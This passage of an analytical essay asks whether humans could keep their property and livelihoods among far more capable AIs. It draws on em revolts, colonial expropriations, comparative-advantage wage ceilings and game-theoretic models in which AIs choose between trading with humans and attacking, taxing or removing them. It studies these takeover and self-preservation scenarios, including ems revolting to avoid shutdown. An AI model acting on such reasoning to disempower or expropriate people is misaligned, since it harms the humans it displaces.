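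Shulman imagines a Google server farm that houses millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another em, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google is about to evict them. Shulman asks whether they would accept this or use politics and violence to take capital from its owners. Many other ems expect the same fate and might join them. In such a fight, numbers, skill and weapons would matter more than legal title, and ems would probably have the advantage in all three. Humans could live off their capital in this world only if whole families of ems regularly accepted death in this way. But anyone who could make ems that obedient could also use them to take over the world.

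Hanson replied that people in poor societies have often accepted mass death and vast inequality without being unusually obedient. He added that owners could make revolt less likely. They might guarantee ems a retirement, perhaps in a cheap virtual world that runs slowly, fit hardware with devices that track and disable it, or introduce new models gradually so that no large group lost its work at once. He also suggested letting other copies of the same mind own the hardware and shut it off.

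Shulman's workers and Assadi's differ mainly in what they own. Suppose humans own 10 units of wealth and the workers facing replacement own *w*. If the workers revolt and win, they keep their own wealth and take the humans'. If they lose, they lose everything. Revolt pays when the chance of winning is greater than

*w* / (*w* + 10).

With no savings, the workers should revolt at any chance of success. They need a chance above 9 per cent with savings of 1, above 50 per cent with savings of 10, and above 90 per cent with savings of 90. Hanson's guaranteed retirement works like savings, because workers put it at risk if they revolt.

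Assadi's plan would let AIs save, but that right is worth little to an AI whose wage barely covers its running costs. If AIs can copy themselves as freely as Shulman's ems, most may be in that position and never save anything. If those AIs rebelled, they would target rich AIs as well as humans, since rich AIs would own more, but humans would probably be the easiest to rob.

Shulman's later paper, *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* (2010), examines pressures that favour groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. An Alice of this kind would not revolt to save herself from eviction, but she would not care about her retirement either, so Assadi's argument would give her no reason to protect idle owners. Shulman warns that such tightly coordinated groups could override human values.

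### What happened to the Cherokees

Yudkowsky and Soares add that, until fairly recently, people didn't even respect the property of humans from other cultures. Assadi answers that conquerors seldom took everything, and expects the worst robberies to happen where the two sides share no law. The Cherokees are hard to reconcile with this view, because they lost their land even though much of the law supported their claim to it.

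Assadi blames the Cherokees' removal on President Andrew Jackson and contrasts it with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy. As Assadi described it to Filan, Jefferson's plan was for the Cherokees to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land. They would give up most of the rest in a "semi-coerced" sale and live on as a partly independent nation. Assadi says Jackson broke the deal out of racism and because the government lacked the means to keep settlers out.

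The two presidents were closer than this suggests. In a private letter of 1803, *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, Jefferson hoped that influential Native Americans would run into debt at government trading houses, because debtors would pay with land. He expected the tribes either to become United States citizens or to move west of the Mississippi. If any tribe took up arms, he wrote, seizing all its land would be an example to the others. His restraint also seems to have depended on the balance of power. In 1792 he thought a war with the tribes would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth. By 1803 he was telling Harrison that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them".

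The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal* likewise reports that Jefferson had thought for years about moving the eastern tribes west. In 1802 the federal government promised Georgia that it would end the Cherokees' title to land there. Jefferson and Jackson both wanted the land, but Jefferson preferred to get it patiently, through debt, while Jackson used soldiers and deadlines.

The Cherokees did much of what American officials had asked. They set up courts, adopted a republican government, published newspapers in their own script and wrote a constitution in 1827. Georgia's legislature responded by declaring their government abolished and offering their land to white Georgians in a lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had violated the Cherokees' sovereign status, but President Jackson refused to enforce the ruling. Three years later a minority faction of Cherokees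 signed a treaty that gave up the land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The principal chief, John Ross, collected 16,000 signatures against it, but the Senate ratified it by one vote. In 1838 the army marched the Cherokees west, and 4,000 to 5,000 of them died.

The expropriation was not total, since the survivors rebuilt their institutions on the new land. But a shared legal system had done little for them, even when they won in court. The case also supports the hen argument, because white landowners did not conclude that they would be next. Tocqueville wrote in 1840, just after the removal, that no country loved property more keenly than the United States. Georgians robbed people whom they had marked off by race, and white owners' property stayed secure. The distinction had nothing to do with productivity, since the Cherokees were farming the land that Georgia took.

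Whether the robbery paid depends on whose accounts one looks at. Removing the south-eastern tribes cost more than 40 times the original estimate and took a fifth of the federal budget in 1837 and 1838, according to Bunk, a site on American history. The Removal Act opened about 100 million acres to white settlement, according to Macmillan's *Indian Policy and the Trail of Tears*. At $1.25 an acre, the minimum price for federal land in 1820, selling all of it would have brought in $125 million, but the government didn't sell all of it. A librarian at the Josephy Library recalls from Saunt's book that federal costs and income from the land were both between $70 million and $80 million, with income slightly ahead. Those figures are unchecked, but they suggest that the treasury roughly broke even.

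The private gains were much clearer. Contractors profited from supplying the marches, and Gray and Jenkins (2023) identify southern landowners and politicians as the people who pressed for removal. These groups got land, while taxpayers across the country shared the cost. A single coalition of AIs that robbed humans would similarly keep the gains while others shared the cost.

Assadi argues that removal was still irrational for the United States as a whole, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and later wars became more expensive as a result. That may be true, but distrust did not stop the United States from acquiring the rest of the land, often cheaply. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) puts the total paid to Native nations for the Louisiana Territory from 1804 to 2012 at about $2.6 billion, far less than the land was worth. That total includes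 later legal settlements, so the owners did eventually recover something through the law.

Historians also disagree about motive, which matters because AIs that didn't hate humans would not repeat a policy driven by hatred alone. Watson, in *If This Great Nation May Be Saved?*, notes that Ronald Satz and Francis Paul Prucha stress contradictory policies and a sincere wish to protect the tribes. The New Georgia Encyclopedia cites racial prejudice, the demand for cotton land and the discovery of gold on Cherokee territory. AIs could want land and minerals even if they had no prejudice against humans.

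### Princes, nobles and exiles

British India and Mexico support Assadi's argument better. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands and titles throughout British rule. Hyderabad's royal house lost its lands and titles only in 1948, after the British had left. Assadi told Filan that in Mexico the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land.

In both places, though, the people who kept property were useful to the conquerors. Princes governed large parts of India for Britain under treaties. The East India Company had annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural heir, but after the rebellion of 1857 the British government stopped this and promised to respect the remaining treaties. Keeping the princes was cheaper than replacing them, and robbing them had begun to look dangerous. In Mexico, Tlaxcala had fought alongside the Spanish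 against the Aztecs. Assadi's own explanation is that keeping the Aztec nobles made Mexico easier to run. Most people in either country were not nobles, and they had to provide the taxes, tribute or labour that sustained the arrangement.

Assadi also tells a story about the Mongols, who are said to have planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and to tax them instead. This argument saved people who could pay taxes out of their work, but it would not obviously have saved people who had only property to tax, since the Mongols could have taken that directly.

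Tasmania is Assadi's most plausible case of total expropriation that was rational for the robbers. The gap in technology was enormous, the two sides shared no law, and, Assadi argues, negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Historians and Aboriginal Tasmanians give a different picture. The University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict* explains that language and old enmities divided the tribes, and that they lacked the numbers to attack the colony's base. But they had leaders who could make a deal, and the colonists did negotiate with them. The Tasmanians had no way to make the British keep their promises. George Augustus Robinson, with the lieutenant-governor's support, persuaded groups to move by promising protection and an eventual return home, Tasmanian Times reports. One leader who received such promises, Manalakina, died in exile in 1835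 without seeing his country again, according to SBS.

The exiles were sent to Wybalenna, on Flinders Island in Bass Strait. In the interview, Assadi called the island Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic. Assadi's essay calls the reasons for the deaths there poorly understood, but the National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846* attributes them to poor living conditions, disease and neglect. It records 134 people exiled in the early 1830s and 47 left when the settlement closed in 1847. The Aboriginal Land Council of Tasmania estimates that about 300 people passed through the settlement.

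Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community, which the Land Council represents, and Wybalenna is Aboriginal land today. Assadi was therefore wrong to call the Tasmanians "basically extinct". Assadi did mention a population descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters, but doubted many other claims to Tasmanian ancestry.

Assadi suggests that even hopeless human resistance might make robbery not worthwhile for AIs. In Tasmania, Aboriginal people resisted fiercely and the colonists lost lives as well as money, but the colonists still took nearly all the land. A review of Nicholas Clements's history *The Black War* in The Conversation reports that colonists killed more than 600 of the roughly 1,000 Aboriginal people in the war zone. The colonists' own death rate was half that of Australians in the First World War.

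| | What the weaker side kept | Law in common | Did the robbers need their work? | Did robbery pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokees | New land further west, some money, their own institutions | Treaties and a Supreme Court ruling, which the president did not enforce | Little; planters had enslaved workers | Yes for planters and contractors; doubtful for the treasury |
| Indian princes | Many kept lands and titles until after independence | Treaties | Yes, as local rulers | Annexation stopped after a rebellion |
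| Mexican nobles and Tlaxcala | Some titles and land | None before the conquest; Spanish law afterwards | Yes, as rulers, allies and workers | Partial robbery, through tribute and labour, paid well |
| Tasmanians | Almost nothing at the time; some land returned much later | None | Little; the colony had convicts | Yes for the colonists, at a high cost in lives |

In the four cases, usefulness to the conquerors is a better predictor of who kept their property than a shared legal system. Conquerors left the most to people they needed for governing or working, and took the most from those whose land others could work. The Cherokees had treaties and a favourable ruling from the US Supreme Court, but lost nearly all their land. The Aztec nobles had no law in common with Spain when the Spanish landed, yet some of them died rich.

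Four cases from a debate are a small and uneven sample, and Assadi could fairly say that in none of them had the two sides first worked under one property law for decades. But if AIs no longer needed humans as workers or allies, humans would have little in common with the princes of Hyderabad. They would be more like the Cherokees, who had good title to their land and a court ruling in their favor, but nobody with the power to enforce the ruling wanted to.

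## Would humans have anything to sell, and would it keep them alive?

In the four conquests, the people whose work the conquerors wanted kept the most. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century that even the best producer of everything can gain by buying from the worst, so AIs that beat people at every task could still have a reason to hire them. But the gain may be too small for people to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour, and the answer depends on the size of that gain.

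### Olives and circuit boards

Suppose that in an hour of machine time an AI can make 100 circuit boards or pick 50 baskets of olives. In an hour the schoolteacher in Porto can make one board or pick five baskets. The AI gives up two boards for every basket it picks, while she gives up only a fifth of a board. She therefore has a comparative advantage in olives, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

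If they trade one board for each basket, the teacher gets five boards for an hour's picking, when she could have made only one herself in that time. The AI gets five baskets for five boards, when picking them itself would have taken as long as making ten boards. Both gain, and both would still gain if the AI became a thousand times faster at both jobs.

But the AI will never pay more than two boards a basket, because at that price it might as well pick its own. An hour of her work is therefore worth at most ten boards, which the AI can make in six minutes. In general, a human wage can't exceed the cost of having an AI do the same work:

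highest wage = machine time the job needs × price of machine time.

If an hour of machine time costs 20 cents, the teacher can earn at most 2 cents an hour. Sixteen hours of work would bring in at most 32 cents, which would not buy a day's food in Porto, let alone water and heating. If the AI became a thousand times faster and machine time cost the same, the most she could earn would fall to 0.002 cents an hour. Trading would still leave her better off than not trading, but not by enough to keep her from starving.

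She might not get the full 2 cents. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory shows that both traders gain but not how they divide the gain, and billions of people selling the same thing would undercut one another. On AXRP, Filan raised the possibility that wages could fall below subsistence, and Salib agreed that a large enough surplus of workers could push them almost to zero.

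*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates comparative advantage with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Alice would pay Betty up to $500, and that limit is high because there is only one Alice. If she could rent a copy of herself for $10 an hour, the copy could do the return for $5, so she would never pay Betty more than that.

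### When machine time is scarce

AIs can copy themselves, so they won't run short of time the way Alice does. But each copy needs chips and electricity, as Salib and Goldstein point out. If chips are scarce and AIs have very valuable uses for them, the price of machine time rises, and so does the teacher's ceiling.

| Price of an hour of machine time | Most the teacher can earn in an hour | Most she can earn in 16 hours |
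|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 2 cents | 32 cents |
| $2 | 20 cents | $3.20 |
| $20 | $2 | $32 |

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It can maintain its own servers better than people can, but the chips that would steer its maintenance robots could be finding primes instead. It may therefore hire people to do the maintenance in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. The better it gets at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by using chips for anything else, so progress in AI could even raise human wages.

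This works only if the AI is short of something that human workers use little of, and always has a valuable use for a bit more of it. Chips fit well because people can live without them, but electricity doesn't because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors, after which chips might be the scarce resource again.

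Humans could not safely rely on scarce chips for long, though, because factories can make more of them. If AIs will pay $20 for machine time that costs 20 cents to provide, anyone who builds another chip factory would profit greatly, and each new factory would lower the price. Wages would stay high only while something, such as a shortage of materials or a treaty, stopped AIs from building more. Coalitions of AIs that feared a rival's sudden advance might well agree to cap one another's computing power, and human wages would then depend on that arms control agreement.

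People may also stay better than AIs at a few jobs for longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein suggest delicate manual work and tasks for which training data is hard to get. They add, more speculatively, that AIs trained on human writing might prefer a human to do certain things. But they think AIs will probably become more efficient than humans eventually at every task the AIs value.

### What happened to the horses

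According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war in 1910. By 1960 machines had made them obsolete for all three, and the US horse population had fallen by 85 per cent, an average of 3.7 per cent a year.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to readers of an earlier post, which had argued that human-level AI would not make human labour worthless. The readers objected that horses must have had some comparative advantage over engines too. That is right, but it didn't help the horses. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but on most farms its work was no longer worth its feed, its stable and its handler's time, because farmers would not pay more for ploughing than it cost to use a tractor.

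The economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines could replace human workers as they had replaced horses. The warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when unemployment passed 10 per cent, but unemployment has generally stayed far below that level since, and median real wages have not fallen as he feared. Most economists now dismiss the comparison.

They have a point, because people can change jobs much more easily than horses can. A ploughman who lost his work to a tractor could learn to drive one, or to keep accounts. But he could do so only because there was still work that machines did badly or expensively, and AIs that did everything more cheaply would leave no such work. The long history of rising wages is also only limited reassurance, because horses were still widely employed in 1910 after decades of radical technological change, and fifty years later most of them were gone.

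The comparison with horses makes human prospects look too bleak in one respect, because people can own property and horses could not. But it also makes the decline look too slow. Owners could shrink the herd over decades by breeding fewer foals, whereas people whose wages fell below subsistence, and who had no other income, would be hungry within days.

### Why people don't hire ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), on the AI Impacts blog, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insets and mending cracks in awkward places. Humans can't force ants to do most of this work, and they don't trade for it because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. Grace thinks the comparison fails because AIs will be able to talk to people.

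Grace also estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and $5 might be enough to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs Grace would expect on the cafeteria floor.

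On those figures, though, the ants are cheaper than a person only if the person takes more than nine minutes to sweep the floor. A $300 robot vacuum cleaner that lasts five years costs about 16 cents a day, plus a little electricity. The ants would also have to be reliable. If they got into the food one day in a hundred and cost the cafeteria $1,000 each time, the average damage would be $10 a day, twice their wages. Even if people could make the ants an offer in a shared language, many cafeterias would still buy the robot.

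Grace allows that language may not be the only obstacle to trading with ants, since an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. People can keep promises, which makes them better trading partners than ants. But ants can do things that humans can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything that humans do. Grace concludes that humans will at some point be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans.

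Even when humans and AIs can talk, explaining a job takes time and effort. Filan imagined server racks so finely tuned that a cleaner could touch some parts with one kind of broom but not another, and explaining this to a human might take more effort than doing the job. Salib agreed that this can prevent a trade. In the olive grove, the AI can do an hour of the teacher's work in six minutes. If explaining the job and checking the baskets takes longer than that, it won't hire her even if she works for nothing.

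One service Grace mentions, leaving a place, needs no skill. Ants that understood an offer could leave a house in return for a plate of honey, which would save the owner the trouble of killing them. An AI might pay people to leave a valley if that were cheaper than driving them out. But it would pay only once, and the people would need somewhere else to go.

### One war or many small trades

Even when AIs gain from human work, they might gain more by killing humans and taking their property. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it compares trading only with being left alone. Salib and Goldstein use a simple game to work out when trade would be the better choice.

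In the game, humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other side. Humans attack by shutting AIs down or retraining them, and AIs attack by permanently disempowering humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against an attacker it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and against a peaceful opponent 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers don't matter, but the game assumes that striking first is an advantage and that war destroys the most when both sides attack.

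A treaty would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case. A law that only protected AIs from deletion would not solve it either. It could keep the peace with the payoffs in the table, but not if a successful attack earned 3,999 instead of 5,000. AIs would also have to trust humans not to repeal the law.

Courts can enforce small bargains, however. Suppose a human offers an AI some computing power in return for work on a vaccine. Each side gains 3 if both keep their word. Without a court, a side that takes the goods and gives nothing back gets 5, so neither risks the deal. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, less than it would get by keeping its word. If AIs had the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, the two sides could keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each would have 5,001, slightly more than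 a successful attack would bring.

This comparison makes peace look safer than it is. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 however many trades came first, but a real attacker would keep its earlier profits. Only future trades can deter it, so at least 1,667 must always remain to deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation also depends on the game having no fixed end. If AIs expected human labour to become worthless in ten years, they could plan to attack shortly before then, and humans who foresaw this would want to attack first.

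The model also does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more trades. But the value of a discounted series has a limit, however long the series runs, so the outcome depends on how much humans have to sell. At 5 per cent a year, an endless series of yearly trades worth 3 each is worth only 63 today, and attacking is worth far more. If the same trade happens every day, the series is worth about 22,400, and peace is worth more than attacking.

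There is good evidence that trade discourages violence between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of these conflicts could do work that the other side valued, and humans may not be able to do work that AIs value. Humans could sell land or minerals instead, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands.

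Their argument also covers only AIs that have something to fear from a war. If war destroys a fifth of everything and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects to end up with 40 per cent, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. An AI with a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys 1 per cent expects to end up with about 98 per cent, so it has no reason to leave humans more than about 2 per cent.

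The five coalitions would be at least that strong. One might protect its human workers from another, but only if the workers were worth protecting. At a ceiling of 2 cents an hour, losing the teacher would cost her employer at most 32 cents a day, or $117 a year.

### Taxes, flight and credit

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more hopeful about AIs that humans cannot fight. Thompson imagines AIs that care nothing for people but want the zinc that people own, and uses four models, each harsher than the last, to show when such an AI would hold back from taking everything.

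In the first model, humans can still punish theft. The AI would most like to steal and go unpunished, but it would rather trade than suffer the penalty. It therefore trades if it believes the threat, which is credible only if

cost of punishing < harm from letting the theft go.

If humans lose 5 by punishing the AI and 8 from the theft, they will punish it, so the AI pays for its zinc. If they lose only 3 from the theft, they will put up with it, and the AI steals.

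The second model has several AIs, each too strong for humans to punish. Each can rob the people in its own territory but not its rivals. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory. Otherwise it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year once people have left, and *T* what it gets every year by skimming. Let *d* be the value it puts today on one unit of next year's income. It skims if

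*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, the AI skims as long as *d* is at least 0.5. Thompson expects AIs to meet such thresholds easily, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and so most of its existence is still ahead. The result also depends on people having somewhere better to go, so the model assumes that the rival would take less.

In the third model, people can't leave, perhaps because the AIs have agreed not to compete for them. The same inequality applies, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing a surplus. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in its subjects' output will tax them instead of looting them. Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but expects a patient one to feed and educate them and give them medical care if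 that raised their output. In both of these models, the AI never pays for zinc because taking some of it is always better than buying it, so humans survive as taxpayers rather than trading partners.

The last model gives the AI only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson's answer comes from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need for themselves, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance, and it will do so if

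*d* ≥ *I* / *E*,

where *E* is what it gains from trade, *I* is what it gains by ignoring humans, and *d* now covers the wait between payment and delivery. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, *d* must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people alone at subsistence.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't impose credible sanctions, they have no way out, and the AI is short-sighted. Some safety researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, hoping these AIs will seek less power, but Thompson warns that short-sightedness could make them more predatory.

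All four models assume that human output is worth having. Thompson defends this in a footnote with comparative advantage, on the grounds that an AI's processing power might be better spent on interstellar engineering than on zinc. But the AI in the third model can only trade, tax or steal. It can't remove the people and use their land and energy itself. Suppose it could, that this would bring in *R* a year after all running costs, and that removing the people would cost *K* once. It would then keep them only if

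*T* + (1 − *d*)*K* ≥ *R*.

Let *T* be 60, *R* 70 and *K* 500. If an AI's *d* is 0.9, the left side is 110, which is more than *R*, so the AI keeps the people. If *d* is 0.99, the left side falls to 65 and the AI removes them. Patience endangers humans here, unlike in Thompson's models, because a patient AI will accept a large loss now to avoid a small one every year. The worst outcome would then be possible with a patient AI as well as a short-sighted one.

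A rough calculation suggests that *R* could easily be larger than *T*. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. A solar farm on that much land, averaging 10 watts per square metre over day and night, would produce 480 kilowatt-hours a day. If each kilowatt-hour were worth 1 cent to an AI after the cost of the panels, the land would be worth $4.80 a day. A person working 16 hours a day would have to produce 30 cents an hour to match it, which is fifteen times the teacher's ceiling.

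AIs might cover the deserts with solar panels before they touched farmland, and while they had empty land to spare, a field in Portugal would be worth little to them. But that would protect people only because AIs had no better use for the land, regardless of what human work was worth.

Thompson's other protections weaken too when people cost more than they produce. A rival AI has no reason to welcome refugees who would be a burden, and nobody pays in advance for zinc that robots can mine more cheaply. Thompson also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to stop harming them accidentally, for instance through pollution, but they would need to own something it still wanted.

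### When buying from AIs drains the buyer

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach the stranger result that people in their model do best by buying nothing from far stronger AIs. A fixed amount of money circulates among agents, human or AI. Each agent chooses what share of its money to spend on its own products and what share on everyone else's, and never changes those shares. It cares only about its average satisfaction per period over the long run.

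Suppose two agents start with 50 cents each. Each dollar an agent spends on its own products gives it 1 unit of satisfaction, and each dollar it spends on the other agent's products gives it 1.5. If they don't trade, each gets 0.5 units per period. If each spends everything on the other's products, each gets 0.75. But if one goes back to buying only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, it ends up with all the money and gets 1. Both are tempted to do this, so the trade collapses, even though it made both 50 per cent better off.

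Trade can last only if each agent at least doubles its satisfaction per dollar by buying from the other, because half the money at 2 units a dollar buys as much satisfaction as all the money at 1 unit a dollar. Even then, not trading is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. An agent that starts buying from one that never buys back will eventually run out of money.

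Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two weaker humans. They assume that a dollar spent on either AI's products always gives any buyer more satisfaction than a dollar spent on either human's. The AIs never buy from the humans, because they always do better buying from themselves. Any money the humans spent on AI products would never come back, so the humans don't buy from the AIs either. In every equilibrium the two groups don't trade with each other, and the AIs add nothing to the humans' welfare.

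These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The satisfaction from a dollar is fixed, so humans can't do what the teacher does with her olives and cut their prices until an AI will buy. The model also treats everything an agent sells as one product, which leaves no room for comparative advantage. Agents don't change their spending as their money runs out or prefer earlier income to later income, and the money supply never grows. Cai and colleagues plan to study different products, discounting and a growing money supply. Until then, the model is weak evidence about what real markets would do, but it identifies a real problem. People who can sell nothing to AIs can't keep buying from them unless they have another source of income.

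The humans in the model avoid destitution by trading with each other as if the AIs didn't exist. Salib and Goldstein also expect a human economy to survive if AIs' time is too expensive for people to hire them. A baker could still trade bread to a dentist for a filling. But the baker needs flour, fuel and a room for the oven, and if AIs want the wheat field or the electricity, they can outbid her. She and the dentist could keep trading only if they already owned what they needed, or owned something that AIs would pay to use.

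## Could humans live off investments, as retirees do?

People who can't sell their work to AIs might still live on what they own. Economists call someone who lives on income from property a rentier. Many retirees are rentiers, and some writers think all of humanity could become rentiers and live very well.

### A small share of a huge economy

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by ems, the software copies of human brains that Shulman feared might revolt. Ems displace people in most jobs, and the economy may double every few weeks. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that humans must all retire, but that collectively they are rich and quickly get richer. If $1,000 kept pace with an economy that doubled every four weeks, it would be worth about $8 million after a year.

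In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the general reason why humans might be able to live off investments. Owners of capital have long received about 30 per cent of the world's income, and workers the rest. If machines do all the work, wages dwindle and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Output also soars, so even a small holding could become a fortune.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel explain why capital's owners have not already come to receive nearly all income. Capital has so far needed workers to use it, and a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As owners add capital, each piece of it earns less and the workers who use it earn more, which has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40 per cent. Robots that need no workers would stay useful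 however many there were, so their owners' share of income would rise towards 100 per cent.

Bostrom accepts that machines might end up owning almost everything, because an investor with both money and skill can earn more than one who has only money. But a shrinking share of a growing economy can still be a growing fortune. Suppose humans start with half of all wealth and their share shrinks by 3 per cent a year. After a century they own

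0.5 × 0.97^100,

or about 2.4 per cent. It doesn't take much of a handicap to produce a decline like this. If AIs earned 30 per cent a year on their wealth and humans earned 26 per cent, humans would end the century with about 4 per cent.

Ten years of 30 per cent annual growth would make the economy almost 14 times larger and humans about ten times richer. A century of it would make the economy about 250 billion times larger and human wealth about 12 billion times larger, but physical limits would surely stop such growth long before then.

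### What the money has to buy

People this rich could buy as many manufactured goods as they liked, as long as those goods stayed cheap. But food and heating take land and energy, and AIs would be bidding for both. If the prices of land and energy rose as fast as the economy, human wealth would end up buying only about a twentieth (0.97^100) as much of them as at the start. Faster growth wouldn't help, because it would raise those prices as much as it raised human wealth.

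How long people could live on their savings would then depend on how far above subsistence they began.

| Starting wealth, as a multiple of what a person needs to live on | Years until it is too little |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23 |
| 5 | 53 |
| 20 | 98 |
| 100 | 151 |

Trammell and Patel report that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, much less than in the distant past, and that this share shows few signs of rising. But if the amount of land is fixed and its owners keep the same share of income, the rent on each hectare still rises as fast as the economy. Trammell and Patel also expect the share to approach 100 per cent eventually, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. While the share was rising, rents would grow even faster than the economy.

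Better technology could grow food on much less land, and energy might stay cheap if AIs built more power stations than they needed. Either would do more to keep people alive than if human investors' shares doubled in value again. Humans could be billions of times richer in goods and still starve, so their survival depends on what sets the price of food and other necessities.

Population growth would also reduce what each person could buy. If the number of people grew by 1 per cent a year, each person's wealth would eventually buy less than a fiftieth of the land and energy it bought at the start. Bostrom imagines that most humans might become very poor "idle rentiers" in a world full of wonders they can't afford. *Superintelligence 18*, from a reading group, describes this as unlikely and argues that people with some investments would do quite well unless they multiplied enormously or lost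 too much of their property to theft or clever manoeuvring.

One defence is to own the means of subsistence directly. If the schoolteacher in Porto has her olive grove, a well and a few solar panels, she needn't care what they would cost to buy, as long as she can keep them.

### Owning a little of everything

People might also stop their share from shrinking by buying a fund that holds a bit of every company. *Machine intelligence and capital* describes the ideal case, in which someone who owns 1 per cent of the world's resources owns about 1 per cent of its machine intelligences and so receives that share of what they earn.

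Humans could live off investments if machines belong to people and serve them. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, questions this assumption. It argues that if AIs can own property, those that seek the best returns will get them and end up controlling all the capital.

Funds also have trouble buying a share of every firm. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms, while index funds hold established ones. Founders who need little outside money can keep most of the gains. To capture everything a new firm made, investors would have to know the most it could pay for capital, and they would know least about the newest industries. If 1 per cent of wealth goes to AIs in each round of investment, the loss compounds.

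Trammell and Patel find signs that ordinary investors are already being shut out. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Firms bear the cost of selling shares to the public to reach a larger pool of money, and they would have little reason to do so if a few owners had nearly all the money. AI might reverse the trend by making it cheaper to value firms and to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt small investors will ever fully catch up.

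Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when automation no longer depends on workers' savings, a point they call "breakaway". Suppose wages are 40 a year and income from machines and AI is 60. Workers save a tenth of their income, or 4, and owners save a quarter of theirs, or 15. If further automation costs 18 a year, the owners are 3 short and have to attract workers' savings. Once the owners' income reaches 80, they save 20 and can pay for it themselves. Edhan and Hellman also find that far-sighted investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to fall.

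Breakaway would hurt people who planned to buy shares later, but not necessarily those who already hold them, since the owners in the model could be human. If AIs own most of the machines, they could finance their own expansion without offering human investors a good return.

An index fund bought early would still slow the decline, perhaps by decades. But Trammell and Patel warn that once a family spent its capital, it could never earn it back, because it would have no wages to save.

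### What retirees have besides savings

Pensioners in Portugal can vote, and so can their children, who might have to support them if their pensions failed. The workers who pay for those pensions are fellow humans who expect to grow old themselves, and most have loved somebody old. Humans among AIs would have savings but perhaps none of these protections, except from AIs that feared becoming obsolete themselves.

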